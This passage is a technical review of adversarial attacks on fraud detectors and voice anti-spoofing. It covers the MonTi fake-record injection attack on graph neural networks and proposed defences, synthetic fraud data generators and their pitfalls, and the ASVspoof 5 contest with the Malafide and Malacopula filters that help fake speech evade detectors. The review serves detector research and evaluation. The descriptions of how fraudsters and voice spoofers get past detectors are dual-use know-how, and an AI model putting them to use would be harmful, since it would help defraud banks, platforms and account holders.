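MonTi had the highest success rate in 25 of 27 comparisons with earlier attacks, and trailed by about half a point or less in the other two. The comparisons leave out one earlier attack on the news and review graphs, where it ran out of memory, and another on the claims graph, where it hadn't finished after five days.

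The attack hardly affected records outside the gangs. On the news graph, CARE-GNN's error rate for these records was 18.7% both before and after the attack. A platform that monitored only overall accuracy would probably notice little change.

### Larger gangs and larger budgets

Choi and colleagues also divided the news gangs by size, counting the gang's articles together with their direct neighbours. The number of fake articles allowed, calculated here from the paper's budget formula, grew with the same count:

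| Gang and direct neighbours | Fake articles allowed | CARE-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 1 | 48.0% → 58.7% | 16.4% → 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 1 to 50 | 51.3% → 83.4% | 11.6% → 28.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 50 or more | 55.0% → 98.7% | 28.7% → 56.1% |

They conclude that GNNs are especially vulnerable to large gangs. But the larger gangs also had larger budgets, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference. A gang in the last row could add at least 50 times as many fake articles as one in the first. Larger real gangs may well have more resources, but a fair test of vulnerability would give every gang the same budget per member. In a separate test, adding more fake articles helped the attack a great deal at first and then made little difference.

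The budgets were large compared with what the gangs had to hide. On average, a gang could add 52 fake articles with about 2,360 links, while the gangs in the test had fewer than 12 fake articles of their own. For reviews, the average budget was 25 fake reviews with about 2,120 links, to hide about five. For claims, it was 19 fake claims with only 130 links, also to hide about five. The smaller number of links may be another reason for the weak results on the claims graph.

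### How much the transformer contributes

To measure the contribution of each part, Choi and colleagues replaced or removed parts of MonTi and repeated the news test with the plain surrogate:

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| Fields copied from random real articles | 78.2% | 77.8% | 25.7% |
| Random links | 79.6% | 81.4% | 39.3% |
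| Same number of links for every fake article | 87.3% | 88.7% | 42.2% |
| No candidates outside the gang | 88.2% | 89.0% | 40.7% |
| Full MonTi | 88.8% | 89.9% | 43.7% |

With random links, the attack achieved 31.6 points against CARE-GNN, compared with 40.8 for the full version. With copied fields, it achieved 30.2, even though about a quarter of the articles in the graph are fake, so some of the copied fields probably came from fake news. Much of the damage to CARE-GNN therefore seems to come from surrounding a gang with many new articles, and careful design adds perhaps ten points.

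The generated fields mattered far more against GAGA. Copied fields raised its misclassification by only 4 points, while generated fields with random links raised it by 17.6. The flexible link budget, which the paper presents as a main advantage of MonTi, added only 1.2 to 1.5 points across the three detectors.

These tests don't isolate the effect of attention. The version with random links still used the transformer to generate fields, and the version with copied fields still used it to place links. No version made both choices at random, and none replaced the transformer with a simpler network.

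The comparison with G-NIA doesn't isolate the effect of attention either. G-NIA raised CARE-GNN's misclassification only to 60.7%, well below MonTi with random links or copied fields. But G-NIA was designed to add a single node, and Choi and colleagues had to extend it to add many, so its low score may reflect a poor fit to the task as much as its lack of attention.

### What the attacker has to know and control

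Choi and colleagues call the attack black-box, but the attacker has the whole original graph and the labels of some records. The surrogate and the target also appear to have been trained on the same records, with different random starting values. Reviews and tweets are largely public, though reliable fraud labels are not. An outsider would find it much harder to get an insurer's claims and the rules that link them.

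The attacker must also be able to create the records that MonTi designs. As with card payments, a real fraudster controls only some of the fields. The fraudster can't choose links freely either, because they depend on what the record contains. For example, a new restaurant review posted in May is linked to every other review of that restaurant from May, but MonTi picks links one at a time. The paper reports no check that a real review could have the links MonTi chose. The paper also merges the different kinds of link into one.

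Realistic attacks could still succeed. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested a different attack on YelpChi, in which a fraudster changed a review's account, rating or date and the researchers then rebuilt all the review's links. Even under this constraint, the attack made two GNN-based and tree-based detectors less accurate than versions that ignored links, as long as accounts were cheap to obtain.

### Defences for fraud graphs

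Choi and colleagues propose two defences but test neither. The first adapts existing graph defences to detect signs of collusion, such as the way a suspicious record's neighbourhood divides into separate groups. The second is adversarial training with a generator. Later work tested related defences against attacks that change links without adding fake records.

GNNGuard, one of the defences they suggest adapting, gives less weight to links between dissimilar records, which *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes as the place where attacks concentrate. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim tested a version of it on YelpChi. In their attack, a fraudster can add links to honest reviews or remove links to accomplices, and each change has a cost. They compared a small budget when new accounts were cheap with a budget ten times larger when identity checks made same-user links unaffordable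 to change. The figures are AUC scores:

| Detector | No attack | Cheap accounts, small budget | Costly accounts, large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network without links | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| Plain GNN | 0.915 | 0.043 | 0.639 |
| GNN with adversarial training | 0.866 | 0.679 | 0.834 |
| GNNGuard-style | 0.917 | 0.169 | 0.850 |
| CARE-GNN | 0.846 | 0.773 | 0.808 |

When accounts were cheap, the GNNGuard-style detector usually ranked a fake review as less suspicious than an honest one. CARE-GNN did much better, but still worse than a network that ignored links. Across six detectors and five graphs, the detector did worse than the network without links in 58 of 90 settings. That network has an unfair advantage here, because this attack changes only links. When fraudsters could alter the fields instead, using links made detectors more robust.

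A simpler defence is to ignore a type of link for any record that has too few of them. In YelpChi, 82% of fake reviews have no link to another review by the same user, so a single added link would determine the entire average for that link type. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim proved that such a minimum helps in a simplified model if the attacker can't add enough links to reach it. On real and simulated graphs, it improved results for 2 of the 17 link types tested, by up to 0.061 in AUC. An attacker with a budget as large as MonTi's could probably reach most minimums.

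Adversarial training worked better against money laundering. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic bank data in which accounts are nodes and payments are edges. The attacker had white-box access and could redirect illicit payments to other criminal accounts, but couldn't add accounts or change anyone else's payments. Redirecting payments lowered the detector's PR-AUC by up to a fifth, but by less than 5% when the attacker redirected no more than 5% of the illicit payments.

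Redirecting half of the illicit payments harmed the adversarially trained detector about as much as random redirection had harmed the undefended one. Without an attack, adversarial training changed PR-AUC by at most 1.3 percentage points. However, the training and the test used the same attack method, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a different attack, or against fake accounts like those MonTi could add.

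A platform could also try to find the fake records. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) describes a detector that checks whether a record's fields fit those of its neighbours. This is difficult on YelpChi, where ordinary fake reviews fit their neighbours slightly better than honest reviews do, with a correlation of 0.306 for fake reviews and 0.293 for honest ones. A coordinated gang produces reviews that resemble each other.

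Certified defences exist for graphs as well as images. *AuditVotes* (2025) reports that, on simulated money-laundering data, its method increased the share of classifications that were both correct and certified, without losing accuracy on ordinary data. Its test on financial data covered added and removed transactions, not added accounts. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) covers added nodes, but only those added before training, whereas MonTi adds them afterwards.

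Making fake records harder to create may help more than a new detector. Dongmo and Fokam Ninyim built a procedure that uses a type of link only if it still helps under attack. When accounts were cheap, the GNN version of the procedure ignored all links on YelpChi and scored 0.836, matching a network that doesn't use links. When identity checks protected same-user links, it scored 0.897. The costs in these tests are assumptions, so a platform would have to estimate what a verified account costs a fraudster before deciding which links to trust.

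## Synthetic fraud for training and testing detectors

MonTi adds fake records to hide real fraud. Defenders also add fake records, but they label them as fraud and use them to train or test a detector. They do this partly because real fraud is rare, which leaves a detector few examples to learn from. The standard dataset of card payments has only 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, or 0.17% (Mishra, 2026, *ERP-RiskBench*).

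Privacy is the other reason to use synthetic data. Banks can rarely share payment records, and the few public datasets have serious flaws. In *CardSim*, a Federal Reserve Board staff paper, Allen (2025) points out that the payments in the standard dataset are more than a decade old and that its publishers masked what the fields mean. In IEEE-CIS, which is also common, every payment on an account is labelled as fraud from the first report until the account closes or 120 days pass, so some of those payments may be legitimate. The labels in synthetic data are certain. In *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics*, Mehta, Musgrove and colleagues (2026) add that a generator can include plausible schemes that nobody has yet tried.

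### Fraud written by rule

The older approach is to simulate ordinary activity and then insert fraud according to written rules. Lopez-Rojas, Elmir and Axelsson (2016), in *PaySim*, simulated a mobile money service because no public data existed. PaySim uses summary statistics from a real African provider to produce normal transactions and then adds malicious ones. Mishra's benchmark includes PaySim data and 500,000 simulated company purchases, 2% of them risky. Its six kinds of inserted problem include duplicate invoices and purchases split to stay below an approval limit. Each case is labeled by type, so a tester can see which types a detector misses.

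The danger is that a detector may learn the rule and nothing else. One simulator that Allen describes labels every payment above a certain value as fraud, which a detector can reproduce perfectly without learning anything about criminals. Allen's own simulator, CardSim, assigns fraud by probability instead, using Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{fraud}\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid \text{fraud})\,P(\text{fraud})}{P(x)}$$

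Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and remote payments make up 60% of frauds but only 20% of all payments. A remote payment then has a 0.001 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 0.3% chance of being fraudulent. Labels assigned using such probabilities are less predictable than labels set by a fixed rule, but any errors in the fraud statistics carry over to them.

In *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), Roth, Tickoo and colleagues at NVIDIA and several banks used rules to generate fraud for five simulated banks, each of which saw only some types. Training a shared detector without exchanging records raised the average F1 score from 0.643 to 0.903. The detector relied on location for fraud that the rules defined by location, and on account age and amount where the rules used those. They take this as a sign that the detector learned sensible signals,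 but it also means that the test rewarded the detector for recovering the rules. They acknowledge that the rules leave out fraudsters who adapt, and that the detector still needs testing on real transactions.

### How CTGAN and a transformer build a row

Learned generators take their patterns from real records instead of written rules. *Modeling Tabular Data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) introduced CTGAN, which Lunga and Sreehari used to make misleading test records. CTGAN adapts the GAN to two difficulties of tabular data.

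The first difficulty is that amounts often form several clusters, which a plain GAN reproduces badly. CTGAN finds the clusters in each numerical column and rewrites every value $c$ as a cluster label and a position within the cluster:

$$\alpha=\frac{c-\eta}{4\phi}$$

Here $\eta$ is the cluster's centre and $\phi$ its standard deviation. If cluster 2 centres on 500 euros with a standard deviation of 50, a payment of 600 euros becomes "cluster 2, position 0.5".

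CTGAN also has to handle rare categories, which a generator can ignore with little effect on its loss. During training, CTGAN picks a categorical column at random, then picks one of its values with a probability proportional to the logarithm of how often the value occurs. In the standard card data, these logarithms are about 6.2 for fraud and 12.6 for honest payments, so when CTGAN picks the fraud column, it selects fraud about a third of the time instead of 0.17% of the time. The generator takes the selected value and random noise as input and outputs all the fields of a row at once, with a penalty if the row doesn't match the selected value. The discriminator scores ten rows together, which makes it easier to detect when the generator keeps producing the same row.

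A transformer can write a row one piece at a time, as a language model writes a sentence. Solatorio and Dupriez (2023), in *REaLTabFormer*, used the design of the language model GPT-2. Their model splits the probability of a row into a chain:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

The model might first choose "credit" as the card type, then an hour that suits credit cards, then an amount that suits both. Each column has its own list of permitted pieces, so the model can't put a country where an amount belongs.

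REaLTabFormer can also generate linked tables, such as customers and their payments. One part of the model reads a customer's row, and another generates that customer's payments in order, each based on the customer's row and all earlier payments. CTGAN can't do this because it generates each row separately.

*TabularARGN* (Tiwald, Krchova and colleagues, 2025) uses the same chain of probabilities but is not a transformer. It consists of small feed-forward networks, one for each column, and shuffles the column order during training, so a user can fix any fields in advance, such as "fraud", and let the model fill in the rest. A separate version for sequences keeps a memory of earlier rows. Some designs combine GANs and transformers, such as the one in *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection through Transformer-Enhanced GAN Oversampling* (2025).

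### Measuring behaviour across payments

Researchers usually judge synthetic tables by how closely the columns match the real ones and by how well a detector trained on them works. But much of fraud detection depends on patterns across rows. Sajja (2026), in *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns*, measured four of them:

- **Timing:** the gaps between payments on one card, and whether short gaps tend to follow short gaps.
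- **Bursts:** the number of payments in quick succession, and the time from a card's first payment to its last.
- **Shared devices:** the number of users on each device or internet address.
- **Rule triggers:** how often fraudulent cards set off rules such as "more than three payments in an hour".

These come in different units, so Sajja divided each error by the difference between two random halves of the real data:

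$$\text{degradation ratio}=\frac{\text{difference between real and synthetic data}}{\text{difference between two halves of the real data}}$$

If the two halves differ by 2 units and the synthetic data differ from the real data by 50, the ratio is 25. A perfect generator would score about 1. The ratio also depends on the size of the dataset. Two halves of a larger dataset differ less, so the same absolute error gives a higher ratio. The raw differences therefore matter too.

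Besides CTGAN and TabularARGN, Sajja tested TVAE, which compresses rows into a short code and learns to rebuild them, and GaussianCopula, a simpler statistical model of each column and the correlations between columns. The usual test of usefulness trains a detector on synthetic payments and measures its AUC on later, real ones. The table compares this AUC with the average ratio for timing, bursts and rules on IEEE-CIS, and with the ratio for shared devices on a separate dataset of online purchases:

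| Training data | AUC on real payments | Timing, bursts and rules | Shared devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.903 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TVAE | 0.806 | 24.4 | 89.3 |
| CTGAN | 0.798 | 32.2 | 99.7 |
| TabularARGN | 0.681 | 36.3 | 17.2 |
| GaussianCopula | 0.523 | 39.0 | 81.6 |

CTGAN had the second-best AUC and the worst result on shared devices. Sajja concludes that the usual test doesn't predict how well a generator preserves behaviour. But the AUC and the shared-device ratio come from different datasets, and on IEEE-CIS alone the two rankings are identical. Four generators are too few to establish a link, but the IEEE-CIS rankings don't support Sajja's claim that there is none.

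Rule-trigger rates differed by 1.1 percentage points on average between the two halves of the real data, so CTGAN's ratio of 22.9 corresponds to an average error of about 25 points. Its synthetic frauds triggered the rule against more than three payments in an hour 36 points less often than real frauds did. A bank that tested this rule on CTGAN's data would greatly underestimate how many frauds the rule catches.

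### How much of the failure comes from the generators

The timing results depend heavily on how Sajja grouped the synthetic payments. Sajja left the card number out of the training data because its 13,553 values would have made CTGAN's input too large. The generators therefore produced payments that weren't linked to any card, and Sajja assigned them at random to invented cards, each with a realistic number of payments.

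Sajja calls this procedure generous because it gives each generator a card structure it didn't produce. But random dealing would destroy the timing of real payments too. A useful control would have been to remove the card numbers from the real data, deal the payments out in the same way and measure the ratio again. Without that control, we can't tell how much of the error came from the generators. The dealing probably had a large effect, because four very different generators got nearly the same results. For example, their scores ranged from 35.5 to 38.0 for the active life of a card and from 31.5 to 32.6 for the length of bursts.

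Of the five measures behind the averages, only the one that tests whether short gaps follow short gaps clearly separated the generators. TVAE scored 5.9 on it, and the others scored between 40.5 and 75.1. Without this measure, all four averages would lie between 29.0 and 30.2. On this measure, the two halves of the real data differed by only 0.0027 in correlation, so even the worst ratio, 75.1, corresponds to a difference of about 0.2.

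Sajja offers a proof that independently generated payments can't have a positive correlation between successive gaps, but it is too general. If many payments fall on one busy day and the rest spread over months, short gaps will tend to follow short gaps even when every time is drawn independently. If the proof held, TVAE's ratio of 5.9 would mean that the correlation among real frauds was at most 0.016, which is almost no pattern. Since it doesn't, TVAE may have reproduced a real pattern, or there may have been almost none to reproduce.

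### Why separate rows can't form a new fraud ring

All four generators produce each row independently of the other rows. TabularARGN links the fields within a row, but the device it generates for one customer doesn't depend on the device it generated for the previous one.

Suppose ten fraudulent accounts share one phone. To invent a new ring of this kind, a generator would have to choose a phone for one account and then give the same phone to nine others. It can't do this if it makes each account separately. It can only draw phones from the ones it has learned, each with some probability $p$. If every user has one row, the number of users $K$ who get a particular phone in a table of $N$ rows follows a binomial distribution:

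$$\mathbb{E}[K]=Np,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(K)=Np(1-p)$$

A phone with one user in the real data has $p=1/N$. In the synthetic table, it disappears 37% of the time, gets one user 37% of the time, and gets two or more 26% of the time. Independent generation therefore creates many phones shared by chance among otherwise unrelated customers.

This fits the scores better than Sajja's description, in which almost every synthetic device has a single user. The purchase data contain more than 137,000 devices for 151,112 users, or about 1.1 users per device. If nobody in the synthetic data shared a device, the difference from the real data would be about 0.1, and the ratio about 22. CTGAN's ratio of 99.7 corresponds to a difference of 0.46, which is possible only if its devices have more users on average than the real ones.

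By the same calculation, TabularARGN's 17.2 is only slightly better than the score for no sharing at all. Sajja attributes the result to the links between fields, which could make certain devices more likely for purchases that look fraudulent. That may be part of the explanation, but the score could also reflect fewer accidental matches. An earlier version trained on only three columns scored 207.4, apparently because it gave a few fraud-linked devices to far too many customers.

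Rows generated independently can reproduce a known fraud ring. A phone with ten users in the real data has $p=10/N$, so it will get about ten users again in a synthetic table of the same size. Sajja claims to prove that independent rows can't produce a table in which a few devices have very many users, but the proof limits only how much one device's count varies between runs, not how much devices differ from each other. Independent rows still can't produce a new ring, which a defender would need to prepare for the next gang.

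Generators that use earlier rows to produce each new one should reproduce timing better. Sajja calls REaLTabFormer a step in that direction but didn't test it, and apparently didn't use the sequential version of TabularARGN. Neither would reproduce fraud rings, because both generate each customer's history separately. Sajja suggests generating several accounts together from a shared hidden variable that represents the group.

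Rule-based simulators can already generate coordinated activity across accounts. Mehta and colleagues simulated pump-and-dump schemes, in which organisers buy a share quietly, helpers push up its price, and victims buy near the peak. Their simulator assigns these roles to accounts and adds unrelated trades as camouflage. Mishra combines rules for the fraud schemes with CTGAN, which generates extra records that resemble the rest of the data.

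### Does synthetic fraud help to catch real fraud?

Replacing real training data with synthetic data lowered AUC by at least 0.097 in Sajja's experiment. The loss can be much smaller on other tables. On a well-known set of census records, *Privacy-Preserving Tabular Synthetic Data Generation Using TabularARGN* (2025) reports an AUC of 0.912 with TabularARGN's data and 0.915 with real data. Good results on ordinary tables are therefore a poor predictor of results on fraud data.

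Most defenders add synthetic fraud to their real data instead of replacing the real data with it. *Q-SYNTH* (2026) reports that frauds from a partly quantum GAN generally improved recall, the share of frauds caught, compared with SMOTE and with a balanced baseline. Higher recall alone is weak evidence that the synthetic frauds help. A detector trained with extra frauds tends to flag more payments, and a bank could get the same effect by lowering the threshold of its existing detector. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a survey, raises the question of whether oversampling adds anything to a strong model with a well-chosen threshold. A fair test of a GAN would include such a model, trained without synthetic fraud, as a baseline.

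Synthetic frauds may also add little new information. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) argues that generators trained only on frauds tend to produce close imitations of known cases. Complex detectors trained on these imitations often had overly optimistic scores and sometimes did worse on new data. The paper's own generator is also trained on honest payments so that it can learn how they differ from frauds.

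A detector's scores depend on the test data as well as the training data. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) tested detectors on a set balanced with SMOTE and on the original set of 71,079 legitimate payments and 123 frauds. Scores on the balanced set were unrealistically good. On the original set, recall was still high, but precision, the share of flagged payments that are really fraudulent, was a concern.

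A balanced test set hides the number of customers whose honest payments a bank would block. For example, if a detector catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, its precision on a balanced set is almost 99%, meaning that almost 99% of the payments it flags are fraudulent. On the original set, the same detector catches about 111 frauds but also flags about 711 honest payments, so its precision is only 13.5%.

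### Leakage from the test set

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. With synthetic fraud, this usually happens because the new cases are generated before splitting the data. For example, if two real frauds are for 900 and 1,000 euros, SMOTE might interpolate between them to create others for 920 and 950. If the researcher then splits the data at random, the 900-euro fraud may go into the test set while the synthetic ones go into the training set. The detector is then tested on a fraud after training on near-copies of it. A GAN trained on all the frauds can cause the same problem.

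Oversampling before splitting the data can greatly inflate a model's scores. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites a review of more than 20 studies on predicting premature birth, whose near-perfect scores fell sharply when the reviewers split the data first. Of the 71 papers on SMOTE methods that the survey examined, 34 state that they oversampled only the training data, 36 don't specify, and one apparently oversampled the whole dataset. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) reports that another researcher found the same inflation on the standard card data. Its own experiment, on customers leaving a phone company, applied SMOTE and a method that gives rare cases more weight before splitting the data, and only SMOTE inflated the scores.

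*Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) deliberately builds a faulty card-fraud detector by applying SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it, then training a simple neural network. The detector was expected to outscore many published methods despite the fault. A record score on the standard card data is therefore not good evidence for a generator unless the paper reporting it explains when the data was split.

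Mishra's procedure avoids this problem by setting aside the most recent 20% of records before any training and fitting CTGAN, SMOTE and numeric scaling only on the rest. Records from the same supplier or purchase order stay in the same fold during cross-validation, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a supplier. A second test set contains types of fraud that are missing from training. For the simulated purchases, however, the held-out test set is also synthetic, so only the benchmark's real data can show whether a detector would catch real fraud.

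### Copied records

Synthetic data protect privacy only if the generator doesn't copy its training records. This is harder to prevent with fraud data, because a generator trained on only a few hundred cases can easily memorise some of them.

A common check for copying measures the distance from each synthetic row to the closest real one. Some synthetic rows will be close to real ones by chance, so the check needs a baseline. *CoRTeC* (2026) compares the distances to a sample of training rows with the distances to an equally large set of rows the generator never received. If the generator copies, its output will be closer to the training rows. Tiwald and colleagues report the share of synthetic rows that are closer to a training row than to a held-out one, which should be about 50% if the generator isn't copying. None of the generators they tested went significantly above that.

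However, an average can hide a few copies. If 1% of synthetic rows are exact copies and the rest are harmless, the share rises only from 50% to 50.5%, but the people in that 1% have no protection. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) notes that critics say similarity checks underestimate the risk. A stronger test is a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. *Finding Connections* (2026) extends this test to linked tables, where a person's whole history can reveal that they were in the training data even if no single row does. Generators that preserve timing and bursts would need this extended test most.

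Solatorio and Dupriez reduce copying by hiding 10% of the values that REaLTabFormer must predict during training. The model learns to output a blank in those places. When it generates new rows, it cannot output a blank and must output another value, so even a memorised row will probably come out changed.

TabularARGN normally protects rare values by merging them into one category. Sajja had to switch this off for the shared-device test because most devices appeared only once and would have been merged into a single device with a huge number of users. The score of 17.2 therefore comes from a version that can output real customers' device identifiers. A bank could replace the identifiers with random codes before training and keep the sharing pattern, but that pattern might still identify a group of accounts.

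Differential privacy adds noise during training to formally guarantee a limit on how much any one record can affect the result. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter limit. Tiwald and colleagues report only a modest loss of accuracy for TabularARGN on census data with $\varepsilon$ at about 2.5. The loss may be larger for fraud, because the noise obscures rare records, which are the ones that matter. When Roth and colleagues applied differential privacy to their detector, its F1 score fell from 0.920 to 0.879 with $\varepsilon=10$ and to 0.791 with $\varepsilon=1$.

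## ASVspoof 5 and the release of research generators

Speech researchers also generate attacks to test detectors, and they share the recordings so that everyone can test on the same ones. The best-known example is ASVspoof, a series of public contests that began in 2015. The fifth contest, held in 2024, was the first to include adversarial speech. Wang, Delgado and colleagues describe it in three papers titled *ASVspoof 5*: a 2024 overview of the rules and results, a 2025 description of the database, and a 2026 analysis of the entries from 53 teams.

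The contest had two tracks. In one, a detector had to distinguish real speech from synthetic speech. In the other, a speaker verification system had to accept one person's real voice and reject other people's voices and fakes. Each track had a closed condition, which limited training to specified datasets, and an open condition, which also allowed outside data and large pre-trained speech models, as long as these didn't overlap with the test data.

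### How the organisers divided the work

The real speech came from audiobooks that volunteers had recorded at home. It covers nearly 2,000 speakers, compared with about 100 in earlier editions. The organisers divided the speakers into three main sets, A, B and C, and recruited two groups of speech synthesis experts.

The first group used set A to build eight synthesisers. The organisers then trained surrogate detectors on real recordings and the synthesisers' output. The second group used set B to build other synthesisers, as well as voice converters, which change one person's recorded speech into another person's voice. Members of this group could upload trial clips to an online platform, see how the surrogates scored them, and adjust their systems, much as a black-box attacker would. Finally, the second group cloned the voices of the speakers in set C for the development and test sets.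 The test set for the detection track contains 138,688 real clips and 542,086 fake ones, made with 16 attacks.

Contestants trained their detectors on the first group's clips. To avoid data leakage, according to the 2024 overview, the organisers withheld the surrogates and the "privileged protocols", which specify the recordings for building each synthesiser and cloning each voice. But the surrogates included RawNet2 and AASIST, and the organisers gave contestants the code for both as baselines, along with the data that had trained the surrogates, so a contestant could have built a close copy of either one.

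The second group made only modest use of the surrogates. The 2025 description shows error rates rising for three of the five contributors. One compared versions saved during training and kept the one that best misled the speaker verification system. Another did the same with the detectors, and the third changed how the system learned to represent a speaker's voice. An error rate doesn't show which part of a synthesiser to change, a problem Cui and colleagues avoided by using a detector's gradient to train their vocoder directly. Because the organisers couldn't measure how far each contributor had tuned an attack, the contest is a poor test of how well such tuning works.

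The organisers also removed clues unrelated to synthesis. Some synthesisers scaled every clip to the same peak volume, and others left unusually short silences at the beginning and end, so a detector could have scored well by measuring these features. The organisers gave all the development and test clips the same peak volume, trimmed the silences at random points, and cut the clips to random lengths between 4 and 10 seconds. Differences in loudness are therefore less likely to explain the results than in the tests by Shin and colleagues. The clues remained in the training clips, so a detector that had learned to rely on them would do badly in the test.

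### Malafide and Malacopula

Seven of the 16 test attacks pass finished synthetic speech through a learned filter. *Malafide* (Michele Panariello and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first such filter, designed to mislead deepfake detectors. *Malacopula* (Todisco, Panariello and colleagues, 2024) then introduced one to mislead speaker verification.

Malafide replaces each sample $x[n]$ of the sound wave with a weighted sum of the samples around it:

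$$y[n]=\sum_i h_i\,x[n-i]$$

The weights $h_i$ stay the same throughout the recording. Like a fixed equaliser setting, the filter can make some frequencies louder or quieter and shift their timing, but it can't add new ones. The attacker uses a detector's gradient to find weights that make the detector rate synthetic speech as more likely to be real. Carlini and Wagner had to compute a new perturbation for every recording, whereas an attacker trains a Malafide filter only once for each synthesiser and can then apply it to clips of any length.

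Malacopula also raises the sound wave to several powers, filters each one separately, and adds up the results:

$$y=\sum_{k=1}^{K} h_k * x^k$$

Here $*$ is the filtering operation from the first formula, and $x^k$ is the signal with every sample raised to the power $k$. Raising samples to a power creates new frequencies, which gives the attacker more ways to change a voice. For example, squaring a pure tone of 200 hertz produces one of 400 hertz.

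A speaker verification model $f$ turns each recording into a vector that represents the speaker's voice. Malacopula's weights bring the vector of the filtered fake as close as possible to that of a real recording $r$ of the target speaker:

$$\min_h\ 1-\cos\big(f(y),\,f(r)\big)$$

Each filter is specific to one synthesiser and one target speaker.

Todisco and colleagues trained the filters on one verification model, used a second to choose the best version, and tested on a third. Error rates rose for all three, and most for the model used in training. But the filters badly damaged the speech, and typical ratings on an automated five-point quality scale fell from between 3 and 4 to between 1 and 2. AASIST also detected the filtered speech more easily than the original for nearly all 13 synthesis methods tested.

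### What the filters did to the baselines

The ASVspoof 5 test set contains both filtered and unfiltered speech from several systems. The table shows the equal error rate (EER) before and after filtering, as reported in the 2025 description. In the last column, the detector is software that estimates speech quality, so a low EER there means the fakes sound distinctly worse than real speech.

| Synthetic speech | Filter | AASIST detector | Speaker verification | Quality estimate alone |
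|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMM-TTS, a synthesiser | Malafide | 16.4% → 50.0% | 44.6% → 34.3% | 43.1% → 9.2% |
| ZMM-TTS | Both | 16.4% → 42.9% | 44.6% → 41.1% | 43.1% → 3.4% |
| ToucanTTS, a synthesiser | Malacopula | 17.6% → 27.5% | 27.5% → 37.1% | 30.1% → 5.3% |
| DiffVC, a voice converter | Malacopula | 21.0% → 19.5% | 10.0% → 29.3% | 9.2% → 0.8% |
| An unnamed voice converter | Malacopula | 31.4% → 27.6% | 15.8% → 34.7% | 20.9% → 1.1% |

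The Malafide filter reduced AASIST to chance-level performance. This was close to a white-box attack, because the filter's weights were trained using an AASIST detector, apparently the baseline itself. But the filter also transferred to RawNet2, raising its EER from 22.6% to 57.6%.

The Malafide filter helped fake speech get past deepfake detectors but made it less likely to pass a speaker check. Someone trying to get into an account protected by voice may have to pass both. Adding Malacopula recovered about two thirds of the loss on the speaker check.

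Malacopula raised the speaker verification error by 10 to 19 percentage points, even though its weights came from a different verification model. Its effect on AASIST was mixed, which isn't surprising because the filter doesn't target detectors.

The last column suggests a simple defence, which is to check audio quality. The quality software wasn't trained to detect fakes, yet it separated Malafide's output from real speech with an EER of 9.2%, while AASIST did no better than chance. An attacker could respond by adding a penalty for poor quality when training the filter. The organisers didn't use human listeners because of the cost, so the software's quality scores are unconfirmed. A quality check would probably not help against the vocoders of Cui and colleagues, whose output listeners rated above the original.

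### Results of the contest

The contest ranked detectors by a cost that weighs the two kinds of error differently. The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as costly as rejecting a real recording. Dividing 0.95 × 1 by 0.05 × 10 gives a weight of 1.9:

$$\text{cost}=1.9\,P(\text{reject a real recording})+P(\text{accept a fake})$$

A system that accepted everything would have a cost of 1. The verification track used a similar cost that also counts accepting the wrong person. The organisers calculated both at the threshold that gave each entry its lowest cost:

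| System | Detection EER | Detection cost | Verification cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best baseline | 29.1% | 0.711 | 0.574 |
| Best entry, closed condition | 8.6% | 0.244 | 0.281 |
| Best entry, open condition | 2.6% | 0.075 | 0.076 |

The best entries in the open condition used large models pre-trained on huge amounts of real speech. Most leading teams in both conditions combined several detectors.

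The 2026 analysis found that, in the closed condition, Malafide made ZMM-TTS speech substantially harder to detect for the better half of the entries, while Malacopula had a smaller effect. The winning entry was an exception because its detection improved for two attacks that used Malacopula. In the open condition, adversarial speech was generally still harder to detect than ordinary synthetic speech, but the gap was much smaller.

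The hardest attack in the open condition was YourTTS, a synthesiser that anyone can download, with a detection cost of 0.33. In the closed condition, it was MaryTTS, an older program that joins short pieces of a person's real recordings. Neither attack used a filter. MaryTTS's output probably contains few of the traces that neural synthesisers leave, and the closed training data included only neural synthesisers. With large pre-trained models, MaryTTS was one of the easiest attacks to detect.

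Compression also affected detection, and Encodec, a neural codec, caused more errors than conventional codecs. Real speech that has passed through a neural codec can contain traces like those a vocoder leaves, so the organisers question whether these traces are still a reliable sign of a fake.

### Thresholds and unfamiliar recordings

The winning detector of the open condition would have passed every clip, including the fakes, at a threshold fixed in advance. The organisers calculated a second cost at a threshold of about −0.64, which suits scores that are log-likelihood ratios. Such a score is positive when a recording is more likely to have come from real speech than from a fake, and negative when the reverse is true. The winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, so they were all above the threshold and the cost was 1.0.

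A simple conversion of the winner's scores corrected most of this error. The contest encouraged teams to calibrate their scores but didn't require it, so the failure is weak evidence about the detector's ability to tell real speech from fake. The failure would matter to a bank that installed the detector without checking the threshold. The third-placed team had calibrated its scores, and its detection cost was 0.138 at the fixed threshold and 0.094 at the best one.

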